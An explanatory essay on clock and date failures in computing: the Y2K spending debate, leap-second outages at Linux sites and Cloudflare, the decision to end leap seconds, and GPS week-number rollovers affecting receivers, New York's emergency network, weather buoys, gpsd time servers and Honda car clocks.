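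The middle row of the table supports Quiggin's argument. If Gartner was right that only a tenth of failures would come around 1 January, the queue would have been short. Gartner also expected only 10% of faults to take two days or more to correct, so assuming two days for every firm is pessimistic. However, it expected the remaining failures to come in "spikes" when programs first ran their daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly jobs, according to CIOL's *Where have all the Y2K bugs gone?* (2000).

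A shared defect can also make repairs quicker. If all 1,000 firms run the same faulty program, its supplier can write one patch for everybody. The wait then depends on how the firms install it. New York's parking meters had a fix almost at once in 2020, but workers still had to install it meter by meter.

Firms that had written their own software had no supplier to send them a patch, and two days could be far too short to repair it themselves. Marcoccio estimated that a medium-sized organization took 30 months on average to repair its critical systems. After a breakdown it would presumably fix the most urgent faults first, but its business would be at a standstill while it did. Extra programmers were hard to find even in 1998. Tillamook, an Oregon dairy cooperative with sales of about $160 million a year, told the Senate hearing that it had two computer staff and had failed to attract any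 more.

Simultaneous failure also removes the usual sources of help. When a hurricane closed one of the American drug distributor McKesson's 36 distribution centers for five days in 1998, the company sent critical orders to two others. A date fault in software that all 36 shared could have left it with nowhere to send them. McKesson expected to spend $30–40 million on Y2K repairs.

At the same hearing, Senator Bennett recalled a Russian nuclear physicist who planned to wait for Y2K, see what broke and buy the fixes from the United States. That might have been shrewd for one plant, but if thousands of owners had done the same, they would all have been calling the same American suppliers in the same week.

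### Who would take the blame

Quiggin thinks large organizations repaired too much because of what their managers stood to gain or lose. Suppose repairs cost a firm $1 million, and without them it has a 5% chance of a failure that costs $10 million. The expected loss from waiting is $500,000, so the firm is better off waiting. But a manager who decides to wait gets little credit for the saving and has a 5% chance of being blamed for ignoring a famous warning. A manager who orders the repairs runs almost no risk, because if nothing fails, the repairs will seem to have worked.

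Lawsuits made the imbalance worse. Jurors in the United States had little sympathy for organizations that ignored a known risk, and this one was easy to understand. Quiggin believes that anyone who sued an organization whose systems failed after it skipped repairs was virtually certain to win. Barton reported that insurers had written date-change exclusions into their policies, so insurance would not have covered the loss. Quiggin offers the risk of lawsuits as one reason the English-speaking countries did the most to prepare, though he also notes that alarming news travelled faster among countries with a common language.

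He gives less weight to lobbying. Consultants did profit from the scare, but he thinks they amplified a worry that already existed. Afterwards, nobody sued over wasted money or tried to assign blame for it.

The same pressures had once discouraged repairs. Anderson's boss warned their bank about two-digit years, was told that nobody could be allowed to oppose the approved plan, and later resigned. Perhaps organizations discourage disagreement with the current plan, whatever it is, which would make them too slow both to start repairs and to stop them.

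Some officials did disagree in 1999. According to the Canberra Times, Australia's foreign affairs department cited estimates in a cabinet submission that March that up to half of the world's governments and companies would have a critical failure, at a total cost of as much as $3.2 trillion. The Treasury called the submission "overly pessimistic" and expected a small economic effect. It noted that, unlike most economic shocks, this one had a known date, so firms could plan other ways to keep producing. Anderson had heard that the British Treasury refused to believe in the problem at all. Finance ministries probably found it easier to be sceptical because their job is to question spending.

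Quiggin suggests officially appointing someone to argue against the consensus, as the Catholic Church once did with its "devil's advocate" in debates over new saints. He also wants proper evaluations of preventive programmes after they end. He doubts that either measure would have stopped the overspending on Y2K, but thinks they might have reduced it.

### The preparedness paradox

Aidan Davison, an Australian environmental researcher, explained to Slate that the preparedness paradox makes precautions hard to defend afterwards. Gartner complained of this problem within days of the rollover to 2000, calling Y2K a "no-win situation". If serious failures had followed, organizations would have spent too little, but because there were few such failures, they seemed to have spent too much.

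A quiet New Year was consistent with both sides' explanations, so by itself it should not have changed anybody's mind, but many people took it as proof. Quiggin cites a survey of 1,750 computer professionals and consumers in which 63% thought Y2K had been mostly hype. The officials in charge, meanwhile, declared their programmes a success.

The paradox is a good answer to people who infer from the lack of failures that there was no danger, but it isn't evidence that there was one. If officials credit their preparations when nothing fails, and would have blamed too little preparation if something had, no outcome could prove them wrong. They could defend a programme against an imaginary danger the same way. To make the claim testable, they need to predict beforehand what will happen to those who don't prepare.

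In October 1998, Gartner predicted that 15% of companies in the best-prepared countries, which included the United States, would have at least one critical failure. It predicted 50% for a group that included Germany and Japan, and about two-thirds for the least-prepared group, which included China. Failures on that scale would have been hard to miss in January 2000, even though companies keep many of their problems private.

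Gartner had a partial excuse, because it had reported rapid progress in Germany and China during 1999. *Y2K smooth so far, but dangers lie ahead* (The Irish Times, 2000) reports Gartner repeating its earlier forecast that fewer than 10% of failures would come in the first weeks of the year. That forecast could be tested, and later in 2000 there was still little sign of the expected failures. Quiggin notes that programmes due to run for years closed within months.

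Sceptics can also make their view impossible to disprove by dismissing each failure as an ordinary bug that somebody would have fixed anyway. Quiggin's prediction of no critical failures could at least be disproved, provided that people agreed beforehand on what counted as critical.

### Deciding in 1997 and in 1999

Marcoccio estimated that a medium-sized organization needed 30 months for the work, so it had to start by July 1997 to finish in time. In 1998 GAO thought it clear that, at their current pace, agencies would not repair every critical federal system in time. An organization starting in 1997 could not know how few embedded chips would fail. Even in February 1999, after ten hearings, the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem said it could not predict what would happen because the data did not exist. The owner of a large date-dependent system therefore had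 to start before knowing how necessary the work was, and starting was reasonable even if the search found little.

Much of the early work produced information as well as repairs. Anderson called Cambridge's effort "instructive rather than effective". By early 1999, the university knew which systems would fail and what each failure would stop, so it could safely have left most of them alone. An owner who had never checked could also have left systems alone, but would have been right only by luck. Fixing things as they break also requires somebody to notice the failure, which took the Sheffield laboratory nearly five months.

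Stopping in 1999 could still have saved a lot. According to Gartner, Y2K took about 5% of computing budgets in 1997 and 30% in 1998, and its figures for 1999 range from 20% to 44%. If budgets stayed the same size, between a third and just over half of the three years' spending came in 1999. Not all of it was avoidable, because organizations needed that year to test repairs already made. McKesson expected testing to take at least 60% of its total effort, and stopping halfway could have been worse than never starting. Neumann's *A Tale of Two Thousands* suggests that serious disruption was possible without the last six months' work, but gives no evidence. The easiest savings were in small firms and in equipment that barely used dates.

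By 2024, Quiggin's position was closer to the engineers' than his talk of a "scare" suggests. In *Y2K: Apocalypse averted or pointless panic?*, he accepts that the repairs succeeded in large organizations whose critical systems needed correct dates. His complaint is about other organizations, such as a government body that mainly produced reports. He had sat on its board, and it was advised to check even the microwave ovens.

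One engineer who replied below the essay had worked on software for medical laboratories and had found faults that would have affected a company testing samples from millions of patients in Queensland. When a laboratory stops, a backlog builds up while samples spoil and urgent tests wait. The engineer thought many patients could have been in serious trouble if all the blood-testing instruments had failed together. Another engineer wrote that a team might check a hundred modules, find nothing, and then discover a serious fault in the next one. Below Quiggin's 2009 post, a commenter recalled that the only part of their organization to refuse repairs had collapsed on New Year's Day, with serious consequences for several days.

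These recollections are unverified, and most are anonymous. The last is still interesting because it compares repaired and unrepaired parts of a single organization.

One reply to the 2024 essay warned of the mess if financial institutions miscalculated their customers' capital gains tax. Quiggin answered that such calculations go wrong all the time and that people mostly fix them when they do. That is a fair answer for one firm's mistake, but if every bank had made the same mistake in the same tax year, the tax authorities would have faced a queue much like the one for the repair crews.

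## Why have leap seconds stopped large computer services?

Timekeepers have added 27 leap seconds to the world's clocks since 1972, and each of the last three, in 2012, 2015 and 2016, disrupted internet services. Unlike the arrival of the year 2000, a leap second happens because people decide to add one. Timekeepers announce each one months ahead, and they had already added 24 before the one in 2012.

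Timekeepers add leap seconds because atomic clocks are steadier than the Earth's rotation. If a day lasts two thousandths of a second longer than 86,400 atomic seconds, the clocks get a second ahead of the Earth in 500 days. *The Leap Second is History. Long Live the 'Leap Hour'* (Dickinson, 2026) gives 500 days as the average interval, although the 27 leap seconds between 1972 and 2016 averaged one about every 600 days. Tidal friction from the Moon causes most of the long-term slowing, while earthquakes and melting ice make it uneven.

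Civil time in most countries follows Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), which runs at the rate of atomic clocks. UT1, another time scale, follows the Earth's rotation. Under the rule in force since 1972, a leap second is due when forecasts show the two approaching a difference of 0.9 seconds, as CGPM's *On the use and future development of UTC* explains. (CGPM is the French abbreviation for the General Conference on Weights and Measures, the meeting of governments that makes the final decisions on units and time.) The International Earth Rotation and Reference Systems Service (IERS) measures the Earth's orientation against distant radio sources and decides when to add a second. According to *The Future of Time* (2011), the IERS usually gives six months' notice and has only added leap seconds on the last day of June or December.

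Six months' notice is short for software. Programmers can calculate leap years centuries ahead, but they can't build future leap seconds into a program, so every machine has to receive notice of each one. The extra second also comes at the same instant worldwide, so places in later time zones get no warning from failures in earlier ones.

### A second that happens twice

The extra second is officially labelled 23:59:60, but most servers' clocks have no separate value for it. They run Linux or a similar system, which stores the time as a count of seconds since the start of 1970 and allows exactly 86,400 seconds for every day. APNIC Labs' *A Postscript to the Leap Second* (2017) describes this scheme as an attempt to meet two goals that can conflict. The count should include the leap second to measure elapsed time accurately, but has to leave it out to convert easily into calendar dates.

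Linux normally handles a leap second by repeating the second before it. At 23:59:59 on 31 December 2016, its count of seconds reached 1,483,228,799 and stayed there for two seconds, while the fractions of a second ran from 0 to 1 twice.

Meta's *It's time to leave the leap second* (2022) includes a few lines of code that a repeated second can break. The program reads the clock, does some work, reads the clock again and subtracts to find how long the work took. Suppose the work takes 10 milliseconds and starts 5 milliseconds before the repeat. The clock shows 59.995 seconds at the start and 59.005 at the end, so the work appears to have taken −0.99 seconds. The effect depends on how the program uses that number.

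Programmers can avoid the problem with a monotonic clock, which only counts upwards and ignores changes to the time of day. It can't give the date, but it measures durations correctly.

### June 2012: the Linux timers

The fault on 30 June 2012 was in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, so it could affect almost any program running on Linux. When the kernel repeated a second, it set its main clock back but failed to update its high-resolution timers, which handle short waits. From then on the timers were one second ahead of the clock.

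Suppose a program had to wait a tenth of a second just after midnight. It set an alarm for 00:00:00.1, but the system's timers were already past 00:00:01, so the alarm went off immediately. The program had nothing to do, so it set another alarm, which also went off immediately, and this loop repeated as fast as the processor allowed. A ten-second wait ended only one second early, which probably did no harm in most programs.

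A blog post written the next day, *leap second 2012* (2012), describes programs using 100% of the processor. The database MySQL and many servers written in Java were at risk. Restarting a program didn't help, because the error was in the kernel underneath it. Setting the system clock by hand did help, because that made the kernel update the timers too. The post attributes the problem to the locks that parts of a program use to wait for one another, whereas Meta attributes it to the timers. Both explanations can be right, because a wait for a lock often has a time limit, and the timers enforce it.

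The leap second affected many sites, including Reddit, LinkedIn, Yelp and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Reddit was inaccessible for 30 to 40 minutes, according to Meta. The post's claim that the leap second "killed half the Internet" is greatly exaggerated, but there seems to be no estimate of how much of the internet's traffic failed overall.

The fault also stopped the airline reservation system run by Amadeus at 10 a.m. on Sunday, Sydney time, and staff at the Australian airline Qantas had to check passengers in by hand. An Amadeus spokesperson, quoted in *Please Look before you Leap a second (take down your servers edition)* (2012), blamed the Linux bug and said the company had a workaround within an hour. The airport queues took longer to clear. Silicon UK, citing the Guardian, reports more than 400 delayed flights, with delays of up to two hours. Bitdefender reports at least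 50, which may be an earlier count. Qantas was at the end of a short cascade that began with a common-cause failure of Linux servers in many unrelated companies.

The blogger also links to an analysis, but was not sure it was correct. According to the analysis, the bug dates from 2008 and developers had fixed it before the leap second. If so, the faulty code was probably too new to be in wide use at the previous leap second, at the end of 2008. It would then have spread to servers around the world for more than three years with no leap second to trigger it, and many of those servers still lacked the fix when the next one came.

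### January 2017: the Cloudflare resolvers

The best-documented leap-second failure happened at Cloudflare, which handles web traffic for other companies and answers domain name system (DNS) queries for them. DNS turns website names into numerical addresses. Graham-Cumming explains what went wrong in *How and why the leap second affected Cloudflare DNS*.

When a customer gives Cloudflare another name instead of an address, Cloudflare's DNS program, RRDNS, looks that name up through one of several internal machines called resolvers. RRDNS times each resolver and favours the fast ones. The resolvers normally answered within a few milliseconds, so when the clock repeated a second during a lookup, RRDNS recorded a negative time.

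RRDNS averaged many readings, so one negative reading did no harm, but several pulled the average below zero. RRDNS passed this average to a function that picks random numbers, which stops with an error if it receives a negative number. Another part of the program caught the error, so RRDNS kept running, but the lookup failed.

Cloudflare had several resolvers in each data center so that service could continue if one failed. The fault was in the code that chose between them, so adding more resolvers would not have helped.

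At the peak, about 0.2% of DNS queries to Cloudflare were affected, and fewer than 1% of web requests returned an error. Only a small number of machines in its 102 data centers had the problem. *Reviewing the 2016 Leap Second* (Strowes, 2017) applies the 0.2% to only the vulnerable kind of lookup, but Cloudflare's own figure covers all DNS queries, so the failure rate among the vulnerable lookups must have been higher.

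The engineers heard about the problem ten minutes after midnight UTC and had confirmed it by 00:34. At 00:55 they tried a repair, which changed one character of code, on a single machine. They tried it in one data center at 01:03, and by 01:23 it was running in the data center with the most errors. They began sending it everywhere at 01:48, and the last errors stopped at 06:45. The repeated second had caused errors for nearly seven hours, presumably because the negative averages stayed in memory until somebody restarted the servers.

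Cloudflare and Amadeus each dealt with the problem after their systems failed, an approach called fix on failure, and it worked fairly well. Cloudflare had written the program, understood it and could patch every machine remotely. Amadeus depended on a kernel that other people had written, but it also found a workaround quickly.

### Why so much practice did not help

Leap-second code runs for one second, at most every year or two. Strowes says leap seconds exercise poorly tested parts of programs and always uncover bugs. Companies replace much of their software between leap seconds, so an uneventful one in 2008 was little evidence that servers would cope in 2012. Y2K was different because a program that got through 2000 would not meet the same trigger again.

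As with Y2K, owners could test in advance by changing a spare machine's clock. Making it insert a second would have exposed the Linux fault if the machine was running programs with short waits. The Cloudflare fault was harder to find. If a test machine makes one lookup a second and each takes 5 milliseconds, the chance that a lookup is in progress when the clock goes back is only 1 in 200, and a single negative reading would not have been enough to trigger the fault. A reliable test would have needed realistic traffic, which few companies can reproduce on spare machines.

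Making the resolvers faster had also made the fault more dangerous, because when the clock loses a second during a lookup, the measured duration is negative only if the lookup takes less than a second.

The repairs made after 2012 could not have protected Cloudflare either. Linux developers could correct the kernel for everybody, but many separate programs were written on the assumption that time never goes backwards, and each program's owner had to find that mistake.

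Even so, the later leap seconds did much less damage. NDTV's *2015 leap second causes minor disruption to internet services* (2015) cites data from the internet company Dyn showing about five minutes of serious disruption, then five more of unusually heavy traffic. The disruption seems to have affected only connections between back-end systems, which users don't see. Amazon traced trouble at its cloud service that day to an outside provider, though some reports blamed the leap second. Besides the Cloudflare errors, the 2016 leap second was followed by a Cisco bug report about certain versions of its router software.

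The 2012 leap second was probably worse than the one in 2015 because its worst fault was in software that everybody shared, and most owners had repaired it by 2015. More companies may also have kept the leap second from reaching their servers by then. NDTV suggests that 2012 was worse because it was the first leap second in over a decade to come in June and not on New Year's Eve, when most people are on holiday. This is unconvincing because 30 June 2012 was a Saturday, and the much milder leap second of 2015 also came in June, on a Tuesday.

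### Spreading the second out

Bitdefender notes that Google avoided the trouble in 2012 because it had anticipated it. The year before, Google had proposed a method called the "leap smear", which Silicon UK describes. The company altered the internal servers that supply the time to its other computers so that they added the second gradually.

In a smear that lasts from noon to noon, 86,401 real seconds pass while the clock counts 86,400. Each counted second is about 12 millionths of a second too long, a difference that will affect hardly any programs. The clock never repeats a second, so programs that rely on time moving forward are safe, and nobody has to check and repair them one by one.

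Its weakness is that there are many ways to smear. Suppose one company starts at noon, twelve hours before the leap second, and another starts at the leap second itself. Both take 24 hours. Their clocks then differ from UTC, and from each other, for a day and a half:

| Time (UTC) | Noon-to-noon smear | Smear starting at midnight |
|---|---|---|
| 6 p.m. before the leap second | 0.25 s behind UTC | Same as UTC |
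| Just before the leap second | 0.5 s behind | Same as UTC |
| Just after the leap second | 0.5 s ahead | 1 s ahead |
| 6 a.m. the next morning | 0.25 s ahead | 0.75 s ahead |
| Noon | Same as UTC | 0.5 s ahead |
| The following midnight | Same as UTC | Same as UTC |

From midnight until noon, the second company's clocks are half a second ahead of the first's. If the second company sends the first a message that takes 10 milliseconds to arrive, the first will record it as arriving 0.49 seconds before it was sent. Smearing prevents such negative durations within each company, but they can still occur between the two. A monotonic clock can't prevent them because the two readings come from different machines.

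CGPM's *Projets de résolution* (2026), the draft resolutions for its October meeting, lists this inconsistency among the reasons to stop adding leap seconds, but gives no example of a mismatch causing an outage. Even if the operators had agreed on one smear, laboratories and others who need exact time would still have had to avoid it, because a smeared second is slightly the wrong length.

### The second that no clock has skipped

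In November 2022 the General Conference voted to raise the 0.9-second limit by 2035 at the latest, which would in practice end leap seconds. Patrizia Tavella, head of the time department at the International Bureau of Weights and Measures, called the decision "historic" (Prothom Alo's *Global timekeepers vote to scrap leap second by 2035*). The delay gave owners of older equipment time to adapt, but within a few years it began to look risky because the Earth had sped up.

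If the Earth gets ahead of the clocks, timekeepers have to remove a second, which is called a negative leap second. The clock would go from 23:59:58 straight to 00:00:00. De Jorge (2026) points out in *Scientists vote to abolish leap seconds by 2027 to prevent internet outages* that nobody has tested this in live computer systems. A job scheduled for 23:59:59 might never run, and anything in progress at midnight would seem to have taken a second longer than it did.

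A skipped second would probably be less dangerous for many programs than a repeated one, because durations would stay positive and computers often jump forward slightly when they correct a slow clock. The greater worry is that the code for skipping a second in kernels, time servers and satellite receivers has never run in service. The 27 positive leap seconds gave people a chance to find and fix faults in the code for adding one.

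In March 2025, a workshop of timekeepers and specialists in the Earth's rotation estimated that the chance of a negative leap second would reach 30% by 2035. According to a draft from the General Conference on Weights and Measures (CGPM), critical infrastructure is largely unprepared, and preparing it would cost industry about as much as Y2K did. That comparison deserves little weight, because the draft gives no figure or method for it and nobody knows what Y2K cost.

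Other forecasts are less alarming. *Should We Expect Further Acceleration of the Earth's Rotation* (2024) found that the acceleration had slowed and that the latest data gave no grounds for fearing a negative leap second. *Lunar nutation effect defines the sign of the Earth rotation rate* (2026) attributes much of the scare to the Moon, whose orbital plane turns once every 18.6 years, changing the length of the day by up to 1.3 thousandths of a second. Even one thousandth of a second a day adds up to 0.9 seconds in about two and a half years. The cycle shortened the day from 2015 to 2022 and has lengthened it since. On this analysis, there is no immediate threat until about 2040, and a more reliable forecast will be possible in early 2028. The 2024 paper also gives the late 2030s and early 2040s as the next period of concern.

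Such forecasts have a poor record. *Difficulties of Preserving the Leap Second* (2008) predicted almost no need for leap seconds until 2024, and then a negative one. But three positive leap seconds were added by the end of 2016, and none of either kind was added in 2024.

### Abolishing the trigger

The timekeepers acted before they knew which forecast was right. In March 2026 the committee that prepares the conference's decisions endorsed a much earlier date for the change, and its minutes give the negative leap second as the reason (CIPM, *Session I of the 115th meeting*, 2026). The General Conference adopted the change on 15 October 2026 (Whitt, *No more leap seconds! Timekeeping is officially changing*, 2026). From 20 May 2027, UTC will be allowed to differ from the Earth's rotation by up to an hour. That difference will probably take centuries to build up, so the leap second of 31 December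 2016 should be the last.

This was a sensible decision even if the calmer forecasts are right. Waiting until 2035 risked an event that nobody had practised, and stopping earlier causes little trouble for most users. According to the draft resolution, delay might also have led organizations to abandon UTC for a satellite system's time, such as GPS time, which has no leap seconds. Different industries would then have kept different times permanently.

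Owners of systems with Y2K bugs had no such choice, because they couldn't avoid the date that triggered the failures. Ending leap seconds doesn't fix code that assumes time never goes backwards. A server's clock can still go back a second when somebody corrects it for running fast, but that usually happens on one machine at a time, whereas a leap second did it to most of the world's servers at once.

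The change creates a problem for equipment that relies on the old limit. Some radio stations broadcast the difference between UTC and the Earth's rotation in a code that can only represent values from −0.9 to 0.9 seconds. The International Telecommunication Union, which regulates those broadcasts, endorsed the 2022 decision at its conference in November 2023. It gave stations until 2035 to handle larger differences, or until 2040 if they could not replace their equipment sooner. It chose those dates on the assumption that leap seconds might continue until 2035.

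One of the union's working parties met in Geneva in March 2026 to revise the code. Under its proposal, stations would keep sending the fraction of a second in the old way, and users would get the whole seconds separately. Some stations plan to stop sending the difference once it exceeds a second. CIPM reports that satellite navigation providers can already cope for many decades, but that some member states may still have concerns.

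Any other software that assumes a difference of less than a second now has a latent defect that will take effect when the difference grows too large. Nobody can predict the year, but the difference will grow slowly and IERS will keep publishing it, so owners who know about the assumption should have years to correct it.

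## What happens when a GPS or computer clock counter runs out?

GPS time has no leap seconds, but its week counter periodically returns to 0, which can also trigger failures. The satellites broadcast a week number, which began at 0 on 6 January 1980, and the time elapsed since the week began. The week number has 10 binary digits, or bits, so it can count only from 0 to 1,023 (2¹⁰ values) before returning to 0. This happens every 1,024 weeks, or about 19.6 years. The first two rollovers were on 22 August 1999 and 7 April 2019 in GPS time. *GPS Week Number Rollover*, a US government page, gives 20 November 2038 for the next. In UTC, the second rollover came at 23:59:42 on 6 April, because the 18 leap seconds added to UTC since 1980 had left GPS time 18 seconds ahead.

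Limiting the GPS week counter to ten bits was probably reasonable. The satellites send only 50 bits a second, according to a reader's comment on Edge's *A GPSD time warp* (2021). The reader guessed that the designers had not thought extra bits worthwhile, since a receiver that lasted less than 20 years could work out the date without them.

### From a week number to a date

u-blox's *GPS week number roll-over workaround* (2019), a note from a Swiss maker of receivers, uses week 10 as an example. It could mean the week of 16 March 1980, 31 October 1999 or 16 June 2019. A receiver that is running can detect the number falling from 1,023 to 0. One that somebody switches on after years in storage has no record of how many rollovers it has missed.

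The simplest rule for a receiver made after August 1999 is to add 1,024 to the week number it receives. Receivers with this rule worked until 6 April 2019 and then went back to August 1999. Most makers use a better rule, similar to the windowing of two-digit years. They set a base week in the firmware, the software stored in the device, and the receiver picks the first week on or after it that matches the number received.

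In one version of u-blox's firmware, the base is week 1,603, which began on 26 September 2010. The satellites were then broadcasting 1,603 − 1,024 = 579. If the broadcast number is 579 or more, the receiver adds 1,024, and if it is lower, the receiver adds 2,048:

| Week beginning | Satellites broadcast | Receiver calculates | Date it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2019 | 1,023 | 1,023 + 1,024 = 2,047 | 31 March 2019 |
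| 7 April 2019 | 0 | 0 + 2,048 = 2,048 | 7 April 2019 |
| 16 June 2019 | 10 | 10 + 2,048 = 2,058 | 16 June 2019 |
| 5 May 2030 | 578 | 578 + 2,048 = 2,626 | 5 May 2030 |
| 12 May 2030 | 579 | 579 + 1,024 = 1,603 | 26 September 2010 |

This receiver gets through the 2019 rollover but fails in May 2030, when the satellites' counter only moves from 578 to 579.

### A different day for each fleet

Every unit with the same base week fails at the same moment worldwide, while units with other firmware keep working. u-blox lists seven last correct dates for its older receivers, from August 2027 to September 2036. The failure date depends more on the firmware than on the model. Receivers of the u-blox 6 generation can fail in 2028, 2030 or 2032, and some will fail on the same day as units of the previous generation.

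Other makers have the same pattern. The Japanese marine electronics firm Furuno calls these dates "internal" rollovers, to distinguish them from the satellites' own (Furuno (2022)). Several have already passed, including those in Furuno's *GPS week number rollover 20 Des 2020* and Furuno (2021). The Norwegian Maritime Authority's *Software update needed for GPS receivers* gives another for receivers made by JRC. Even a single owner can have several dates to deal with. *Effects of GPS Rollover on Weather Buoys and C-MAN Stations*, a notice about the US National Data Buoy Center's equipment, forecast trouble in four separate years or months:

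| Equipment | Date | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| 29 of 45 US coastal weather stations | April 2019 | A visit to each station |
| 23 of 106 US weather buoys | July 2019 | No update from the vendor, so the Center was writing its own correction |
| Furuno FA-100 ship-identification units | 20 December 2020 | Replacement |
| Some Furuno GPS receivers | 20 June 2021 | Replacement |
| US tropical ocean buoys | 2021 | Normal maintenance |
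| Other Furuno receivers and communication sets | 2 January 2022 | An update for some models, replacement for others |
| Some JRC receivers | 15 May 2022 | Software update |
| US tsunami-warning buoys | 2023 | Normal maintenance |

Scattered failures make it easier for repair crews to keep up, but they attract less attention, and an owner whose equipment worked normally after April 2019 could easily conclude that it was safe. The failure comes nearly 20 years after the maker fixed the base week, when the maker may no longer support the product. The Maritime & Coastguard Agency's *Safety Bulletin 25 Furuno navigation & communication equipment (incl GMDSS)* (2021) warned British ship operators about the January 2022 date less than three weeks beforehand. It had 31 entries for affected equipment, 21 of which had no remedy.

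The effect of a wrong date depends on the receiver. u-blox says its receivers use the calendar date only for display, so positions and the time of day stay correct. But the Maritime & Coastguard Agency warned that the Furuno units might give wrong positions or none at all until somebody restarted them from a menu. Furuno added that equipment showing the wrong date loses its official approval, so the ship carrying it might no longer meet the rules.

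Some repairs could make the scattered failures happen at the same time again. u-blox suggests that customers move the base to week 2,047, which keeps the date correct until 13 November 2038. Every receiver with that setting, whatever its age, would fail the next day, a week before the satellites' own rollover.

### August 1999

Many receivers had no adjustment for the first rollover. In Japan, about 95,000 car navigation units, roughly a quarter of the total, went blank at 9 a.m. on a Sunday. Their makers had spent a year warning registered owners and offering free replacement chips, according to The Japan Times' *You are here* (1999). The 95,000 figure seems to count unrepaired units rather than reported failures. One maker, Pioneer, received about 600 hotline calls and repaired the units free of charge (Commercial Motor's *GPS error limited to faults in Japan*).

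Little happened elsewhere. Transport Topics' *GPS Rolls Over With Little Fuss* quotes a US Coast Guard officer who had heard of only a few wrong dates and temporary losses of tracking. The day before the rollover, Boeing (1999) announced that it had tested its airliners and that the rollover would not affect them, adding that they never navigate by GPS alone.

### April 2019

The second rollover did more damage to organizations than to drivers. It shut down NYCWiN, the wireless network New York City had built for its emergency services and other agencies after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The best account is *NYCWiN Incident Assessment* (2019), which the city commissioned from Gartner, a consultancy that had forecast Y2K failures twenty years earlier.

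Each of NYCWiN's radio sites had a GPS receiver because the sites had to keep exactly the same time to pass connections from one to another. At the rollover, the receivers lost their lock on the satellites. The sites ran on stored time for a while, but their clocks drifted apart and the sites dropped out one by one during the night. About ten city agencies lost service, and the network was not fully working again until 17 April, eleven days after the rollover.

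In 2008 the city's technology commissioner told councillors that the network would be protected by 400 sites, two duplicate control centers, backup generators and several separate fiber routes. These protections could not help when outdated firmware put every receiver at risk on the same night.

New firmware was available before the rollover. The city's contractor, Northrop Grumman, would have had to visit every site to install it, but nobody raised this with the city. The Department of Homeland Security had published a warning a year before the rollover. *Memorandum on GPS 2019*, a copy of that warning, advises anyone who gets the time from GPS to find out which of their systems do so, ask the manufacturers about the date and update the firmware.

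Gartner puts much of the blame on the network's age. It cost over $40 million a year to run, and the city had asked agencies to leave it by June 2019. Few people would have wanted to update hundreds of receivers that were due for scrap. Police and fire services had already begun moving critical systems to commercial networks, which probably limited the harm. Gartner's technical explanation fits the timing, but it is second-hand, because Gartner relied on documents and 51 interviews and did not examine the equipment.

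The Data Buoy Center found the problem in its weather stations two months before the date, Eos reported, but its engineers reached only 10 of the 29 affected stations in time. The other 19 went down. Five of those were around Cook Inlet in Alaska, where forecasters serving fishing boats have almost no other data, and staff hurried to repair two of them before a storm. Two stations in Maine were not repaired until August. Two months would have been plenty of time to send a correction over the internet, but many of these stations can be reached only by boat or aircraft.

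Boeing told reporters that "a limited number of 787 airplanes" had shown the wrong date, which kept them on the ground in China for a time (GPS World's *GPS Week Rollover grounds Aussie weather balloons, Boeing planes*). Honeywell had supplied the GPS equipment in all the cases reported by then. It had sent two letters in March about the rollover, according to a news report that the RNT Foundation reposted. The same report describes a flight from Singapore to Shanghai that left four and a half hours late. Boeing's tests in 1999 could not have covered the 787, which did not yet exist.

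Official warnings also allowed for unexpected failures. Three days before the rollover, the FAA's *Global Positioning System (GPS) Week Number Rollover Event* told airlines that certified equipment should handle it but that some equipment might not meet the standards. In Australia, the supplier of weather-balloon equipment told the Bureau of Meteorology about the fault only after the rollover. The bureau, which normally launches 56 balloons a day from 38 places, had to stop launching them.

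### The time servers of October 2021

In 2021 a programmer's safeguard against wrong dates nearly caused a new rollover. The free program gpsd reads GPS receivers and passes the time to servers, which distribute it to other computers through the Network Time Protocol (NTP). The safeguard, in versions 3.20 to 3.22, treated the week number as wrong and subtracted 1,024 from it if the number was above 2,180 and the receiver reported fewer than 19 leap seconds.

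Gary Miller, who maintains gpsd, had expected a 19th leap second by the end of 2022, so a receiver that reported a later date but only 18 leap seconds would be giving inconsistent data. But Miller miscalculated the week, using 2,180, which ended on 23 October 2021, instead of 2,242, the last week of 2022. From 24 October 2021, an affected server's clock could go back to March 2002.

Correct arithmetic would only have postponed the fault to 1 January 2023, because the 19th leap second never came. Edge adds that Miller meant the check for the program's automated tests, not for live signals.

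Another programmer, Stephen Williams, found the mistake by luck. Williams maintained a separate copy of gpsd, noticed the problem while testing after bringing in some of the newer code, and reported it on 21 July 2021. Miller corrected the code within three days and warned users on 26 July in *GPSD time will jump back 1024 weeks at after week=2180 (23-October-2021)* (Miller, 2021). The corrected version came out in early August.

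That left everyone else about eleven weeks to install the new version. Miller had too few volunteers to repair the older versions as well. One server operator complained that the announcement of the new version did not mention the bug. In late September, Tok pointed out in *Keeping Track of Time* (2021) that a wrong clock could lock people out of their systems, because common login methods depend on the time. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, published its warning to operators of critical infrastructure, *GPS Daemon (GPSD) Rollover Bug* (2021), only three days before the date.

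Very little seems to have gone wrong. In Marco's *NTP (GPSd)*, a discussion among people who run public time servers, one participant found just two servers that might have had the fault, one in the United States and one in Britain. Most servers compare several sources. If one of five gives a date in 2002 and the other four agree on 2021, the server ignores the first. Redundancy of this kind failed in New York, but it worked here because the sources did not all run the same software. If three of the five had used a faulty version, the server could have accepted the wrong date.

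Several participants were safe because they were running version 3.17, which predated the mistake. An update from the previous two years could have introduced the fault, although keeping software up to date is the usual advice about rollovers and is generally good. The discussion covers only public servers. A private network with a single GPS clock would have had no other time source to check it against, and nobody appears to have counted those networks.

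### The Honda clocks

From the start of 2022, owners in the United States, Canada and Britain reported that the clocks in Honda and Acura cars built between 2004 and 2012 had gone back to 2002. The clocks reset every time the car started (Engadget's *Shoddy coding has some Honda cars stuck in the year 2002*). One owner opened a diagnostic menu and found the GPS date set to 19 May 2002, exactly 1,024 weeks in the past, according to Slashdot's *Honda Clocks Are Stuck 20 Years In The Past*.

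The Furuno receivers that failed on 2 January 2022 went back to the same date. The two products may have shared a component, or their makers may have chosen the same base week. No evidence has emerged that Honda used Furuno's parts.

Honda told owners, without saying why, that the fault would last until August 2022 and then correct itself (CarBuzz's *Honda clocks have time travelled back to 2002*). A receiver 1,024 weeks behind would have reached 1 January 2003 on 17 August 2022, so the clock's software may have rejected any date in 2002. If so, the hour would have been correct again from August, but the underlying date would still have been wrong.

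### A longer week number

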